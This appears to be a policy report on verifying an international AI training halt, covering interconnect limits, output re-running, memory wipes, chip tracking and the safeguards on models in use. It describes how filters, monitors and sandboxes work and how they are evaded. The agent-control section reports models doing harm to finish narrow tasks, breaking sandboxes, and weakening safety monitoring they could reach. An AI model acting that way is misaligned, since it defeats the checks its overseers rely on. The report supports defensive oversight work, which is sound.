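States have agreed before to share a technology's benefits while restricting its most dangerous form. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and allow the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect their nuclear material. In exchange, they keep the right to civilian nuclear power and can expect help with it. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

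In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own weapons.

The closest precedent for AI may be the 2009 agreement between the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two activities that can yield material for a bomb, and buys its reactors and fuel from abroad. A state could similarly give up frontier training and accept inspection in return for guaranteed access to the best existing models. The Diffusion Framework offered something similar, but it asked countries to protect American technology, not to give up training.

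The failures of nuclear controls also show how a state could exploit a halt. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its promise of peaceful use came without adequate inspection. Iraq did join, but it worked on a bomb away from the declared sites that inspectors visited. The International Atomic Energy Agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. A state that received chips in return for joining a halt could similarly use them for forbidden training, build a secret data center, or leave once it had enough chips.

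The comparison is weaker in other respects. A power reactor can't be used to attack anyone, and its fuel needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb. A finished AI model can help with hacking without modification, so sharing it spreads some of the danger. Suppliers would have to keep safeguards on the models they offered, and would probably withhold the most dangerous ones.

A reactor with fresh fuel can run for a year or more after its supplier stops deliveries, whereas a supplier can cut off access to a model on its own servers in minutes. The faster cutoff makes cheating easier to punish but also makes the promise of access less attractive. In June, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 although they had done nothing wrong, and a government that remembers this may prefer to train its own model. Giving that government the weights or chips would reassure it, but the supplier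 could not be sure of getting either back. Several countries could host the models together and agree on when any of them may cut off access, but each would have to trust the others to guard the weights.

The largest difference from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is who has to stop. The treaty mostly restrained states that did not yet have the bomb and let the nuclear powers keep theirs. A training halt has to restrain the leading AI states first, and the United States and China don't need anyone's permission to use AI. Access to models could persuade other countries to join them, but these two would need a different reason to stop, such as fear of what the other might build. In that respect, a halt would be more like the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles.

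## Can inspectors tell inference from training?

The later missile treaties worked partly because American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles. To check a training halt, inspectors would have to find out what chips are doing as well as count them, because the same chips can train a model or run one. But no company wants to show a rival state its weights, code or customers' messages.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into three parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the jobs a data center reports are what its owner says they are, that the chips there did nothing else, and that nobody has chips hidden elsewhere. Most of the technical methods help only with the first two.

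### Training moves far more data between servers

To train a large model, a developer runs many copies of it at once and gives each copy different text. At every step, each copy computes how every weight should change, and the copies then exchange and average these updates so that they stay identical.

A single copy of a large model needs dozens of chips, which exchange a lot of data in both training and inference. Training and inference differ in the traffic between copies. Copies that serve customers handle separate requests, so they don't need to exchange data with each other, and only the prompts and answers have to pass in and out.

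Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate this difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one full set of updates comes to

671 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes (TB).

Each copy sends and receives about that much at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 268 gigabytes (GB) a second, counting both directions. For inference, they consider a unit of 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, the unit needs

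72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes (MB) a second.

Training therefore needs about 186,000 times as much communication as inference. The estimate is rough because training steps can take more or less than ten seconds and many chips generate text more slowly than assumed. But even if it were 100 times too high, training would still need about 1,860 times as much.

Inspectors can exploit this gap with an interconnect limit, which slows the connections between units so much that updates hardly get through, though prompts and answers still do. At 10 MB a second, about seven times what the 72-chip unit needs, sending the updates from a single ten-second step would take 37 hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggested groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside it.

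### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small working version. Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, supervised the work. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, with an ordinary network cable. Software on each server counted the data that passed along the cable.

The training tests were fine-tuning runs on two small language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights. These runs stood in for pretraining because they changed all the weights and exchanged full updates. The inference tests used a 70-billion-weight model to generate text and other models to generate images and five-second videos. The tests included images and video because these files are much larger than text and might have exceeded any limit strict enough to stop training.

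| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, either model | 2–3 GB a second on average |
| Writing text | About 0.01 MB (10 kB) a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB (700 kB) a second |
| Generating video | Under 1 MB a second, with long gaps between bursts |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150–200 MB a second, with almost nothing in between |

A limit of 1 MB a second would have allowed all the inference and kept the ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Video caused less traffic than images because the chips spend so long computing each clip. Images came fairly close to the limit, so a busy image service might need a higher one. The 72-chip unit in the earlier example would also need a higher limit, since it uses 1.4 MB a second for text alone.

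The last row of the table shows a deliberate attempt to evade the limit with low-communication training, which researchers developed so that distant data centers can work on one model. Each server trains its own copy, and the copies combine their progress only occasionally, in this experiment every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange was still far above 1 MB a second and set off the alarm.

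Preventing such a run is harder than detecting it. Under a strict limit of 1 MB a second, the low-communication run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours to send. The ordinary run sent its 10 TB in less than an hour and a half, at roughly 2 GB a second. The strict limit would have slowed the low-communication run about 20-fold, whereas Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a reasonable limit would slow training about 100-fold. The slowdown could be quite different at the frontier, where the updates are much larger but the chips also take longer to compute them. Low-communication methods are also improving.

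The experiment did not test reinforcement learning, which is the most important gap, or fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that the limit may not work against either method. Much of the traffic from reinforcement learning may look like ordinary use, because rollouts are inference.

They acknowledge other shortcomings. Four chips are a poor model of a data center, and the experiment left out many techniques that large services use. It also left out the experimental jobs that take up much of an AI company's computing, and other uses of AI chips such as weather simulation. An interconnect limit can't show which model is running, and it doesn't stop training that is small enough to fit inside one unit. Loading a model onto the servers exceeds the limit, so inspectors would have to allow an exception, for example for weights that first pass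 through a server they trust. The monitor was software on the owner's machines, and an owner could easily falsify its readings, so a treaty would need equipment that inspectors control.

The method's great advantage is simplicity. Engineers could install a software version in a couple of weeks, and it reveals only how much data moves, because the data can stay encrypted. That would be enough for a company that wanted to show good faith, but not for a government that suspected a rival of cheating.

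### What reinforcement learning would require

The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is pessimistic about the methods that exist so far. Its author, who studied the question for about a week, thinks that current prototypes would hardly slow training at all, mainly because reinforcement learning needs so little communication. Any one of three stronger measures would probably make training impractical with today's algorithms:

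- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation or memory in a data center
- memory wipes every few minutes
- checks on outputs that are accurate enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of the traffic available for hidden data.

The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to adapt to such a measure, if they could at all. Governments could use that time to prepare more robust checks. If AI were already greatly speeding up research, developers might adapt much sooner. Nobody had demonstrated any of the three at the required level when the essay appeared, although its author later judged the first and third workable at short notice. The thresholds are one person's estimates, but they give a rough standard for judging the methods below.

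### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

MIRI's Naci Cankaya has drafted a detailed system for checking outputs. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that the owner and the inspector represent hostile states and that neither trusts the other's equipment. The system would work like this:

1. A simple device, a network tap, reads the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers. For each block of data it calculates a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone changed the data. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
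2. The tap sends the hashes to the inspector and the owner. The owner recalculates them to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The owner keeps the data itself and a list of the jobs it belongs to.
4. At any later time, the inspector can pick hashes at random. The owner must then put the matching data into an isolated computer system inside the data center.
5. In that system, each side's own computer checks the data against the hashes and runs the declared model again on the recorded input. It then compares the new output with the recorded one.
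6. If the two computers agree, they release a verdict and nothing more.

An owner who can't produce the matching data fails the check. If the data matches but the new output differs from the recorded one, either the owner's description was false or there was a technical fault, and the two sides investigate. A server that had secretly been training would have trouble passing, because running the declared model on the same prompts would not reproduce the recorded traffic.

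With random sampling, inspectors need to re-run only a small share of the records. If one in every 1,000 records is false, an inspector who checks 5,000 of them has a 99.3 percent chance (1 − 0.999^5,000) of finding at least one false record. For a service that gives a billion answers a day, 5,000 is 0.0005 percent of the daily total. Smaller frauds take longer to find. If one record in a million is false, a day's sample has only a 0.5 percent chance of including one, but a year of daily samples has an 84 percent chance.

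This calculation assumes that inspectors can recognize a false record. But a model can give slightly different outputs for the same prompt, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, and a cheater could try to hide data among them. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, such checks are probably achievable with a year's preparation but are unlikely to reduce hidden data below 1 percent of traffic, which is 100 times the level its author thinks necessary. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes a newer prototype designed to overcome the variation in outputs.

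False alarms could also wreck an agreement. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous evidence, and wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

Under this design, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The remaining risk is that the inspector's equipment might leak it. Cankaya thinks solving this with a chip that both sides trust is close to hopeless. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's system, each side trusts only its own computers, and the parts that both must trust contain no computing logic. One of these parts is an optical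 splitter, which copies a signal by letting light pass between two joined strands of glass. An inspector can examine it with a microscope.

Cankaya aims for the system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. In a separate note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's upfront price. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the data center is harder. The estimate also excludes the guards, cameras and isolated computers that the system needs. Most of the parts are already available, but the full design is still a draft that Cankaya published to invite criticism.

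### Wiping memory

Even if every recorded answer is genuine, a server might hold something else in memory, such as a partly trained model. Wiping the memory would destroy it. Amodo Design, a company that develops verification equipment, has tested a method that samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*.

The inspector sends the server a short starting value, and the server uses it to calculate enough meaningless data to fill its memory. The inspector then asks what is stored at randomly chosen locations. The server has about a thousandth of a second to reply, which is long enough to look up the answer but too short to recalculate it. If the owner had kept 1 percent of the memory for something else, 500 questions would have a 99.3 percent chance of revealing this. Afterward, the owner reloads an approved model.

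The answers reveal nothing about the owner's models or customers, so the main drawback is the time the wipe takes. Amodo Design estimates that it could wipe a tray of Nvidia GB200 chips in about 43 minutes, not counting the disks. With 15 TB of disks, the wipe would take about 24 hours, because disks write slowly once their fast cache is full. The company extrapolated these figures from tests on other hardware and has already corrected them once.

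One 43-minute wipe a day would take up 3 percent of the servers' working time, which seems acceptable. A 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work, so the disks would have to be kept outside the monitored units. But even 43 minutes is far too long if the servers need wiping every few minutes.

According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the wipe would also have to cover more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory. Amodo Design thinks it can leave less than one gigabyte untouched by using a very small operating system, but it has not yet worked out how to include the chips' drivers or how to wipe the network switches.

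### Proofs of compartmentalization

A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, proposes telling inference from frontier training by whether the work can be divided into small, separate jobs. All inference divides naturally this way, since each answer depends only on the model and its own prompt, but frontier training can't, because the final weights depend on all the training text.

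For the report's 500-billion-weight model, reading a million-token prompt takes about 10^18 FLOP and 2 MB of input. Training the model took 10^26 FLOP and 33 trillion tokens, or about 66 TB. The training run therefore needed 100 million times as much computation as the prompt and 33 million times as much data. A data center could rule out a training run of that kind if it could prove that all its work consisted of separate jobs no bigger than a long prompt.

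The paper proposes ways for a data center to prove this without revealing confidential information or interrupting inference. It argues that no data center could pass while training a frontier model, even with an algorithm designed to fool the test. The interconnect experiment can't support a claim that broad, because it tested only one low-communication method. Engineers would still have to show that the proofs work in a real data center at a reasonable cost.

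Reinforcement learning may also be a difficulty, because rollouts are small, separate jobs too, and a data center could produce them for a model that someone else was training. Inspectors would probably have to check which weights the servers were using as well as how the work was divided.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An AI company could use one to prove that an approved model produced a particular answer while keeping the weights and the prompt secret. Inspectors would then not need to re-run the computation in an isolated system. Cankaya treats these proofs as a possible replacement for that system once they become practical.

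Cryptographic proofs of inference currently take too much computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, and proposes a lighter alternative. As a rough estimate for frontier models, suppose that a proof takes 200 seconds for a model with a billion weights and that the time grows in proportion to size. A proof for the 500-billion-weight model would then take about 28 hours. Nobody could prove a billion answers a day at that speed. Proving a random sample of 5,000 a day would keep about 5,800 machines busy around the clock, which is expensive but conceivable for a company with a million chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have made the proofs much faster over the past two years and that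 real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible.

Facts about training are harder to prove. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that today's compute thresholds rely on developers' own reports, which nobody has a technical way to check. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs could provide one, although other researchers have recently judged such proofs impractical at frontier scale.

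A proof of this kind would be most useful under a compute ceiling, where a developer needs to show that a permitted run stayed below the limit. It would not be enough to verify a halt, because proving that one computation took place as described does not rule out others on the same chips. Inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

Inspectors could use power meters to estimate how much computing a data center had done, then compare the total with its declared jobs. These measurements reveal little about a company's secrets, but they are imprecise, and Baker and colleagues list several unsolved technical problems.

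### Security features on chips

Some processors can already prove cryptographically which program they are running. Anthropic describes using this technology, called confidential computing, to protect its models, with processors that also encrypt their memory and switch off debugging tools. But sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not yet well established, so Anthropic relied on its cloud providers for physical security.

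Some AI chips now have similar features. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that these features usually can't handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and give limited protection against physical tampering. Users also have to trust the manufacturer. An American company may trust Nvidia, but the Chinese government has good reason not to.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more thorough version. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could read everything going in or out. The second processor could report that a model's training had used less computation than a set limit, without revealing the exact amount. It could also enforce the limit by blocking any work that would exceed it. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and might permanently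 disable the chip.

A device like this could eventually do most of what the other methods do, more accurately. It could even check reinforcement learning, because it would detect every change to the weights. But it would have to withstand attack by a state that owned the chip and had unlimited time. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early ones to be less secure. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

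Whoever sets the rules for these devices would have great power over their users. Petrie and colleagues describe an option in which the second processor blocks the AI chip unless its owner installs regular updates, perhaps every three months. A government that controlled the updates could shut down chips for reasons unrelated to the halt. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

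The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it can show | What it might reveal | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limits | Servers are not exchanging large updates | Amounts of traffic | A couple of person-weeks for a software version | Simple version works; reinforcement learning untested |
| Recording and re-running | Outputs came from the declared model | Little, if the isolated system is secure | Below 10% of hardware cost (Cankaya's goal) | Draft design and partial prototypes |
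| Memory wipes | Servers kept no hidden model | Almost nothing | 43 minutes to 24 hours per wipe (Amodo Design's estimate) | Early tests |
| Proofs of compartmentalization | No job was part of a frontier training run | Nothing confidential, if the proofs work as intended | Not yet clear | Proposed protocols |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A stated computation took place | Nothing beyond the statement | Hundreds of seconds or more per query | Too slow for routine use at the frontier |
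| Chip security features | Which code ran, and perhaps how much training it did | Little, if the chip is secure | New or modified chips | Basic features exist; not secure against a state |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually rely on a combination of such checks. But they expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices.

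### Chips that nobody has declared

All these methods work only on chips that inspectors can reach. A government could put an interconnect limit on every declared server and still train a model in a secret data center.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas a cheater can spread training over several modest buildings. Ownership of the chips already in use is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and that Google alone has about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Inspectors could start with these companies, counting their chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

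The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on this kind of tracing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the plan, reports the group's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would find the chips partly through sales records, as under the MIRI treaty, and then move them to sites that both countries could inspect.

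The smuggling described in the previous section is a reason to doubt that figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Sales records show who first bought a smuggled chip, but that may not help inspectors find it. Even if inspectors located every legal chip in China, they would have to find about 95 percent of the smuggled ones to leave only 1.5 percent of the country's computing power hidden. They might manage this if the Chinese government cooperated fully, but it would not do so if it planned to cheat.

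By the same estimate, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, so inspectors who could trace only 98.5 percent of them would miss 30,000. At the speed used in this report's earlier examples, 30,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI treaty's ceiling, in about 23 hours, and 10^26 in a little over three months. The inspectors therefore couldn't guarantee that nobody had broken a low ceiling, but they could still make it much harder for a cheater to go far beyond the frontier.

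The hidden share also determines how strict the checks on declared chips need to be. Suppose that the checks slow training on those chips by some factor and that hidden chips train at full speed. The training capacity that remains, as a share of what the country would have without a halt, is

hidden share + (declared share ÷ slowdown).

| Slowdown on declared chips | Capacity left if 1.5% are hidden | Capacity left if 5% are hidden |
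|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 6.4% | 9.8% |
| 100 times | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 times | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| No training at all | 1.5% | 5.0% |

If 5 percent of the chips are hidden, replacing checks that slow training on the declared chips 100-fold with perfect ones lowers the remaining training capacity only from 6 to 5 percent. Once checks achieve that slowdown, inspectors would do better to look for hidden chips. The formula assumes that the declared chips aren't secretly used to support training on the hidden ones. If they could be, for instance by producing rollouts, even a small hidden cluster could do much more, so the checks have to cover reinforcement learning.

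Hidden chips also become more useful over time. At the pace of algorithmic progress quoted earlier, 30,000 chips could do three years from now what would take 480,000 today. A halt that also slowed research would slow this gain, and the hidden chips would gradually wear out. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Plan A therefore treats the agreement as a way to gain a decade or two, not as a permanent solution.

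Governments would have to rely mostly on older methods to find a secret data center. A cluster of 30,000 chips draws perhaps 45 to 60 megawatts, as much as a large town, and needs builders, engineers and researchers. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start all of these with little preparation, and these methods could expose a secret site that network taps would miss. How well they work depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal or frightened they are. A government that runs a small project with carefully chosen staff, and punishes their families if they talk, might keep it hidden for years.

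## What safeguards would the models in use need?

Even if inspectors can prove that a data center runs only finished models, that doesn't show how people use them. Preventing misuse takes other measures, many of which AI companies already use. Of the 20 ways to monitor or restrict inference that Ansari examined in September, 15 rely on technology that large providers already sell.

Ansari also rated each measure against adversaries with different resources. The table gives the number of measures, out of 20, that rated as adequate:

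| Adversary's resources | Against a user of the model | Against whoever runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

These are largely one researcher's judgments, but the pattern makes sense because most safeguards work only while the company controls the weights. The company can refuse requests that pass through its servers or close a user's account, but anyone who runs a copy of the model on their own servers can leave out the filters and limits.

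### Access by tier

A company can offer its most dangerous model only to people it trusts. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave organizations that maintain important software time to repair it before attackers had a similar model. At launch, Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations.

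Anthropic still releases its top model in two forms, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Organizations that do security or biomedical work can now apply for Mythos, the less restricted form, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Developers can also offer narrower access to a model. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that business customers can use Mythos through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. Many defenders need only this kind of tool, and it is much less useful to an attacker than an open-ended conversation, provided that it checks who owns the code.

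Defenders without Mythos miss some flaws that it would find. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3 percent. An unnamed security company also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. But Anthropic's test also means that an attacker using Opus 5.5 without safeguards would have most of Mythos's ability, at least on flaws like those in the test. Restricting only the top model would therefore achieve little if the next one down had no safeguards.

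Approved customers can also be careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 200 organizations has a 1 percent chance each year of losing control of its account. The chance that at least one does in a given year is about 87 percent. A stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights because the company can close it, but the company has to notice the theft first.

RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for access tiers, but complains that nobody outside a few companies and the US government knows who sets them, by what criteria, or how an excluded organization can appeal. Some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have received. An executive order of 2 June gives the US government voluntary early access to models above a classified threshold. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models, but a published law defines its powers.

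RUSI also warns that a company negotiating alone has little leverage against a government, and that being that government's trusted partner may be worth a lot of money. Both are reasons to doubt that companies and officials will set the limits based on safety alone.

A halt would make this complaint more serious, because those allowed to use the best model could keep their advantage for years. A law that created the halt should therefore require published criteria for access, reasons for each refusal, and an appeal to someone other than the company. Foreign governments that gave up training in return for access would probably want a say in the criteria.

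### What filters block, and how often they fail

Filters, the classifiers introduced earlier, check a model's answers as well as users' requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply
- high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as writing exploits or breaking into a system at its owner's request
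- low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- harmless work, such as fixing known flaws and reading security logs.

The filters on Fable 5, the first model of this line, should block everything in the first two categories and nothing in the last. They also deliberately block much of the low-risk work, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. With this margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter usually gets only a harmless answer.

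In biology, the margin was initially so wide that Fable 5 refused almost every question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) attributes this to the company's tests, which showed that the model could significantly help someone make a weapon. Harmful and useful work are also hard to tell apart in this field. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A later update let through many more questions about health and education, but Fable 5 still declined professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

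When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead. This reduces performance somewhat, even on unrelated work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a test of command-line tasks because of its cyber safeguards, although none of the tasks involved hacking. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the older fallback model. If so, the attackers got past the safeguards without reaching the strongest model.

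Anthropic published one of the few absolute failure rates in early 2025, for a previous generation of its filters. The company's later figures mostly compare one version with another:

| Filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 version, 10,000 computer-generated attacks | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the filter |
| Early 2025 version, ordinary requests | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
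| Fable 5, August update | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to the older model |
| Fable 5.2 compared with 5.1 | About 55% fewer blocks (60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology) |

All these figures come from Anthropic. A fall in blocked requests is an improvement only if the requests that now get through are harmless. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, and it found no evidence of a critical bypass in Fable 5.1. It also reports that US government testers considered Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong. But none of these findings includes the share of dangerous requests that the current filters miss. A government that relied on filters during a halt would need someone other than the developer to measure that share.

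Even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes on a large service. Suppose a service gets a billion requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is dangerous. A filter that stops 99 percent of the dangerous requests blocks 9,900 a day and misses 100. If it also blocks 0.4 percent of the harmless requests, it turns away about 4 million of them, or about 400 for every dangerous request it stops. If the company narrows the filter to block fewer harmless requests, it will usually miss more dangerous ones.

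An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of getting past the filter, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Closing the account after five blocked attempts would cut that to about 5 percent. Whoever runs the filter therefore needs to monitor accounts as well as single requests.

A halt could make filters more useful. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses is based partly on how much a bypass adds to tools that anyone can already get. Tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious before the flaw became public in December 2021. Today the same trick rates zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A filter on any model likewise loses its value once open-weight models catch up with that model. A worldwide halt with a low ceiling could prevent them from catching up.

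### Customer checks, logs and incident reports

Closing an account does little if its owner can open another. Large AI providers can trace requests to an account, but Ansari notes that this falls short of the identity checks banks make. Anthropic showed the same weakness in June, when it could not check nationality. Checking every user would be expensive and intrusive. Checking only customers who buy a lot of inference is more practical, since there are far fewer of them and they usually have contracts already.

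Companies also limit how fast each customer can use a model. In May 2026, Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest paid tier 30,000 input tokens a minute, and some on its highest standard tier 10 million. If all the tokens an agent used counted against these limits, a hacking attempt that used 50 million tokens would take 28 hours at the lower limit and five minutes at the higher one. A thousand attempts would take more than three years at the lower limit and three and a half days at the higher one.

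However, these limits exist mostly for commercial reasons. At OpenAI, customers reach higher tiers by spending more, and the top tier requires $1,000. Under a safety rule, the company would raise a customer's limit only after checking who they were and what the work was for.

Logs help a company find misuse that it could not see in any single request. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic keeps the traffic of both models for 30 days, partly to catch abuse spread over many requests. That may be long enough to detect a cyberattack but not a biological project. The novices in the laboratory trial described earlier worked for eight weeks, so by the end, a 30-day log would no longer include most of their questions from the first month. OpenAI also keeps its monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can ask it to keep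 nothing.

Keeping everyone's conversations for longer would put their privacy at risk. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveilling communications, and notes that the law on it is unsettled. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the records of flagged accounts and the largest customers for a year or more and delete the rest quickly, though this would miss a patient attacker who never triggered a filter.

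Incident reports let others learn from what a company finds in its logs. A bypass that works on one company's model may work on another's, so companies should have to report serious ones to a government office that can warn the rest. Anthropic has promised to share significant bypasses with the US government and has set up a program for outside researchers to report them. A legal duty to report would also need a deadline. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened, too late for a report to help contain it.

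### Keeping agents within limits

A filter screens for dangerous requests, but an agent can do damage while carrying out a harmless one. Software outside the model can check each action against a list of permissions before it takes effect, and require a person's approval for the risky ones. A sandbox lets an agent run programs on a computer system isolated from everything else. Of the four large providers in Ansari's survey, only OpenAI supplied a ready-made sandbox for general agent work, while the others mostly left customers to build their own.

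People or other models can also read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This works only to the extent that the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and researchers have shown that it doesn't always.

Both kinds of control failed to prevent incidents in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes two of the incidents partly to poor operational security, including in a test where staff had deliberately given a model internet access. It also names two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better sandboxes can contain an agent with these faults but don't remove the faults. Permissions and monitoring also have to run where the agent can't change them, since OpenAI's agents have already weakened safety monitoring they could reach.

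### Protecting the weights

Fable and Mythos share weights, so anyone who stole Fable's would also have Mythos, without any of the safeguards that run on Anthropic's servers. A thief who trained the model further would also break the halt.

A company can slow the copying of a model by restricting how much data leaves its servers. This is practical because customers mostly receive text, which takes up very little space. If each unit of 72 chips could send out only 10 megabytes a second, copying the one-terabyte model in the earlier example from one unit would take about 28 hours instead of two, and an alarm could sound long before the copying finished. A thief who controlled many units could take a small piece from each, so the company also has to monitor the total. The same equipment could serve both these limits and the interconnect limits that inspectors might use.

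Other measures include keeping fewer copies of the weights, requiring two people to approve any access to them, and encrypting them wherever possible. A halt might make it harder to keep fewer copies, because companies would put the weights on more servers as they moved training chips to inference. Fable 5 was also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of its weights were presumably in several companies' data centers.

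Outsiders cannot easily tell how secure leading developers are in late 2026, partly because developers have good reason not to publish the details. RAND, an American research institute, judged in 2024 that protecting model weights against the most determined attacks by the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably require help from national-security agencies. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay suggests that at least one leading company still sees important gaps. A government planning a halt should therefore assume that a major state might be able to steal a frontier model, and should make independent security tests an early condition of leaving the models in use.

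### Open-weight releases and approved models

Publishing a model's weights has much the same effect as having them stolen, except that everyone gets a copy. A halt on training doesn't forbid a company from publishing the weights of an existing frontier model. The halt would need a separate rule against releasing the weights of models above a set level of capability.

Before releasing a model's weights, developers would have to test it with its safeguards removed, because users can train those away. The test should also use the best available agent software and a large amount of inference compute. If the model could give serious help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, developers would keep its weights private. They could still release less capable models to researchers, small companies and countries that don't want to depend on foreign servers. Researchers who need to study the weights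 of a stronger model could do so at a secure site.

A national rule would not bind foreign developers or affect copies that people already have. Ansari cites an argument that restricting open weights without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. A worldwide halt that tracked chips would partly answer this objection, but many existing open models run on so few chips, or such ordinary ones, that inspectors could not track them.

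Governments could also keep a list of approved models. Each entry would contain a hash of the weights, the tests the model had passed and the uses it was approved for. Inspectors who re-run recorded outputs would need most of this list anyway, to know which model to run.

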